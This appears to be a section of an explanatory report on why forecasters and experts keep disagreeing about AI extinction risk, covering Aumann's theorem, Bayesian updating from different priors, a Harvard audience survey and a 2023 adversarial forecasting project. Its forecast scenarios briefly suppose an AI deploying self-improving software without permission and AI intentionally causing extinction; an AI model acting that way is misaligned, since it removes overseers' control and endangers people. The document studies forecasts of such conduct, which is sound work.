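| Standing panels, since 2008 | Published research and members' judgment | Agreed reports | Whether loss of control is plausible |

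### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people who know each other's probabilities cannot disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) summarise those conditions in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Both people must start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence, and must update correctly on the evidence they see. Their current probabilities and their rationality must also be common knowledge, which means that each person knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

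Under these conditions, people can learn a lot from each other's probabilities alone. Suppose two people both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One sees evidence that is four times as likely if the risk is real, and rises to 31%. The other sees separate evidence that is half as likely if the risk is real, and falls to 5%. If they know they both started at 10%, each can work out from the other's number how strong the other's evidence was. Both can then multiply the starting odds by 4 and by 1/2 to get odds of 2 to 9, or 18%, even if they never describe what they saw.

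People who don't know each other's starting points can't infer the strength of each other's evidence from their forecasts, because a forecast of 31% could come from strong evidence or from a high starting point. Bostrom and colleagues consider it especially doubtful that people in real disagreements have identical priors. The assumption clearly didn't hold in 2023, when, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans got there.

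The other conditions of Aumann's theorem also failed. The two groups largely distrusted each other's analysis, so they had no common knowledge of rationality. Some people's forecasts also depended on how long they spent on a question, which made their numbers a poor guide to their evidence. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone in these projects was irrational to go on disagreeing.

### How the same evidence can widen a gap

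People with different priors can learn the same thing, interpret it in the same way, and end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic puts a risk at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 20%. Both then see evidence that they consider five times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by five. The sceptic's odds go from about 0.001 to 0.005, a probability of 0.5%. The worried person's go from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of 56%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 55.

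More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring them together, as long as each piece is independent of the others:

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 56% | 55 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 86% | 84 |
| 3 | 11% | 97% | 86 |
| 4 | 38% | 99.4% | 61 |
| 6 | 94% | 99.97% | 6 |

Someone who watched only the first three steps might conclude that one of these people was ignoring the evidence, although both responded to it perfectly. The worried person's odds are always 250 times the sceptic's, because each new piece of evidence multiplies both by the same number. Reassuring evidence brings their forecasts together faster. If the first piece had been five times as likely if the risk isn't real as if it is, the forecasts would have fallen to 0.02% and 4.8%, less than five percentage points apart.

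Real participants also disagreed about what the evidence meant. In 2023 they couldn't agree whether explosive economic growth would be a good sign or a bad one, so even a series of clear events might not have brought their views closer together.

### Do people disagree because they haven't heard the arguments?

Some informed groups probably do go on disagreeing. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

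Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who already knew the subject moved less:

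| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Only two of the ten self-declared experts in the last row changed their answer, so the row provides almost no evidence that the event reassured experts. The overall pattern is more convincing, and it's what we would expect if arguments mostly move people the first time they hear them. Someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change their estimate when they hear it again.

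The event also created a disagreement between newcomers and people who knew the subject. The two groups gave similar estimates beforehand, but afterwards the newcomers were more worried. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Neither change shows that they became more accurate. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, and that they studied only one speaker. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction. People also rated their familiarity only after the event, and an hour with an expert may have changed how much they thought they had known.

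Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much of the disagreement in 2023, because by the end the sceptics could list the main arguments for worry. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 worried participants were satisfied with the other group, which makes it less likely that the two sides were simply talking past each other.

The sceptics' understanding of the worried group's arguments wasn't perfect. When asked for the best arguments for worry, sceptics were much more likely than worried participants to say that people should take precautions against a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. That is a good argument for caution, but someone can accept it and still put the risk at 0.1%. The worried group mainly argued that the outcome wasn't so unlikely.

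### Assuming the same events

The two groups still disagreed when they assumed the same events, which suggests that different expectations for the next few years did not cause the disagreement. At the start, the worried group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics'. If evaluators such as METR found the abilities described in the project's best crux, the worried group's median would be 25% and the sceptics' 1%. If an AI wrote software that was better at writing AI, and deployed it without asking permission, the medians would be 30% and 0.21%. If major powers went to war, they would be 40% and 0.20%.

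Good news about alignment wouldn't close the gap either. Both groups considered a scenario in which, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem agreed that a theoretical solution should work. Experts chosen by the worried group would decide whether this had happened. The worried group's median would then fall to 2%, but the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%, leaving a twentyfold difference. Similarly, economists' long-run forecasts of employment differed widely even when they assumed the same AI scenario.

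The two groups had different expectations for 2030. The median worried participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. But neither would have changed their forecast of catastrophe if the government had required the tests. The sceptics expected more from AI on at least one question, giving it a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the worried group gave it 10%. AI has since proved famous theorems. If that is enough to meet the question's criteria, the sceptics made the better forecast, but being right about mathematics is very little evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

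### Which outcome they disagree about

Differences in definition explain much of the apparent disagreement between studies, since "catastrophe" can mean $100 billion of damage in one and extinction in another. They explain less of the disagreement between people who answered the same question. Sceptics often argued that killing every human would be very hard, so Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast for such an event before 2100 was 32% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is larger.

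Splitting the outcomes by cause gives a clearer picture of where the two groups part ways:

| By 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People misuse AI and average well-being falls sharply | 2% | 4% |

The medians in the first row differ by a factor of 600. In the last row, the sceptics are the more pessimistic group. They were not generally confident that AI would turn out well, and several considered a 1% risk of extinction high. But they doubted both that AI systems would end up with goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone and that people would fail to stop them.

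### Starting points and the burden of proof

Each group had an analogy that made its own view on that question seem natural. One sceptic asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. A worried participant answered, in effect, that no hatred is needed, since humans reshaped most of the planet's surface for their own purposes and other mammals had no say in it. No experiment can show which comparison fits an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

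The participant known as Teshi called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success", because it treated survival as the normal outcome, and called the worried group's reasoning "default-failure". People see no need to explain the outcome they treat as the default, so they expect the other side to supply all the evidence.

The two sides also wanted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted real-world evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous. Worried participants gave more weight to theory and thought history was a poor guide to a technology that would radically change the world. This would explain why eight weeks of argument had so little effect. If one side mostly offers theory and the other mostly offers historical rates, each can understand the other's argument and still find it weak.

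Different starting points fit the results better than any other single explanation. People with different starting points would still disagree after learning the arguments, assuming the same events and using the same definition, and this is what happened. But Rosenberg and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. The starting points also aren't necessarily reasonable, and people may have chosen them to suit conclusions they already held.

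### What peers owe one another

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally reliable at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. The first friend would be wrong to insist on $43 just because it was their own answer. On this "conciliatory" view, peers who disagree should move toward each other. Bostrom and colleagues similarly say that people should allow for their own fallibility and adjust their probabilities when others disagree.

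Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, replied that the original evidence still counts. If one friend added correctly and the other made a mistake, the numbers on the bill support the first friend's answer, and averaging the two answers would ignore that. This is a good reason not to give both sides equal weight in every disagreement. But it's hard to act on, because the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure.

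The conciliatory view is harder to apply to disputes more complex than splitting a restaurant bill. Adam Elga, who defends a version of the view, points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions. Each side can therefore think the other has a poor record on the subject and isn't a peer. The two groups in 2023 were in a similar position, because they also disagreed about theory, history and how quickly societies change.

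Superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate overall in the 2022 tournament, so neither group had much reason to consider itself better at forecasting. Someone who accepts the conciliatory view and considers the tournament a fair test should move a long way towards the other group's position. But someone could reply that the tournament was mostly about other subjects, and that experts did better on AI.

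People mostly trusted those who already agreed with them. If by 2030 the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1%. Otherwise it would fall to 0.02%. The corresponding medians for worried participants were 28% and 17%. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their forecasts if prominent alignment researchers halved their own estimates. A sceptic at 0.1% had little room to go lower, but could still have halved their forecast. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views might not be a reason to change one's own.

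Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't tell whether people would follow their peers because they expected new information or because they wanted to fit in, though they think the first is more likely. Either way, if people discount whatever the other side finds convincing, adding experts from that side won't help much.

### Explanations the evidence can't separate

The evidence suggests that unfamiliar arguments and different expectations for 2030 are not the main reasons well-informed groups disagree. It can't distinguish between different starting points, distrust, prior commitment and a lack of feedback, because under any of these we would expect people to listen carefully but hardly change their views.

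Recruitment makes it harder to tell why informed groups go on disagreeing. The 2023 project chose people because they disagreed. Its results can still show how far committed people move, since the sceptics could have raised their estimates by a few points after 80 hours of work if they had found serious gaps in their earlier thinking. Recruitment had a large effect at Harvard too. The audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone spoke, compared with 16.2% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey. That difference is more than five times the effect of the event itself, although the wording and the date account for some of it. But selection can't fully explain disagreement about AI, because members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave very different forecasts even though its organisers didn't recruit opposing camps.

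Commitment to a view could sustain disagreement in several ways. People who mostly talk to others who agree with them may become more extreme through group polarization, long before they join a researcher's debate. They may also look harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike. The Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, a page about the psychologist who worked on both the tournament and the 2023 project, describes five experiments in which 7,040 people read research summaries that differed only in how morally desirable their conclusions were. People who found a conclusion offensive were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible or deny that research could answer the question.

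Those experiments weren't about AI, and they don't show which camp is biased. A worried person can say that sceptics don't want to face a frightening future, and a sceptic can say that people who have built a career on AI risk don't want to find out that the risk is small. In an article described on the same page, Gregory Mitchell and Tetlock argue that anyone who claims to see the hidden motives behind other people's views must show that their own thinking is free of such distortions, and neither camp has shown this.

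Researchers could learn more by starting with people who have no settled view. Half, chosen at random, would spend several weeks with an advocate who is worried about AI and then several weeks with a sceptic. The other half would meet them in the opposite order. If the order made a lasting difference, commitment to the first view people heard would be an important cause of disagreement. If it made no difference but people still ended up far apart, their starting assumptions would be a more likely cause.

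Better feedback would help, whatever started the disagreement. News about AI may already have done more than debate to bring the panel's experts and superforecasters closer together. But even quick feedback doesn't guarantee agreement. In the survey by Isch and colleagues, some scientists kept their original hypothesis after seeing the results of experiments they had designed with their opponents, and said the evidence for it was strong. Forecasters who disagree about extinction have no such experimental results to discuss.
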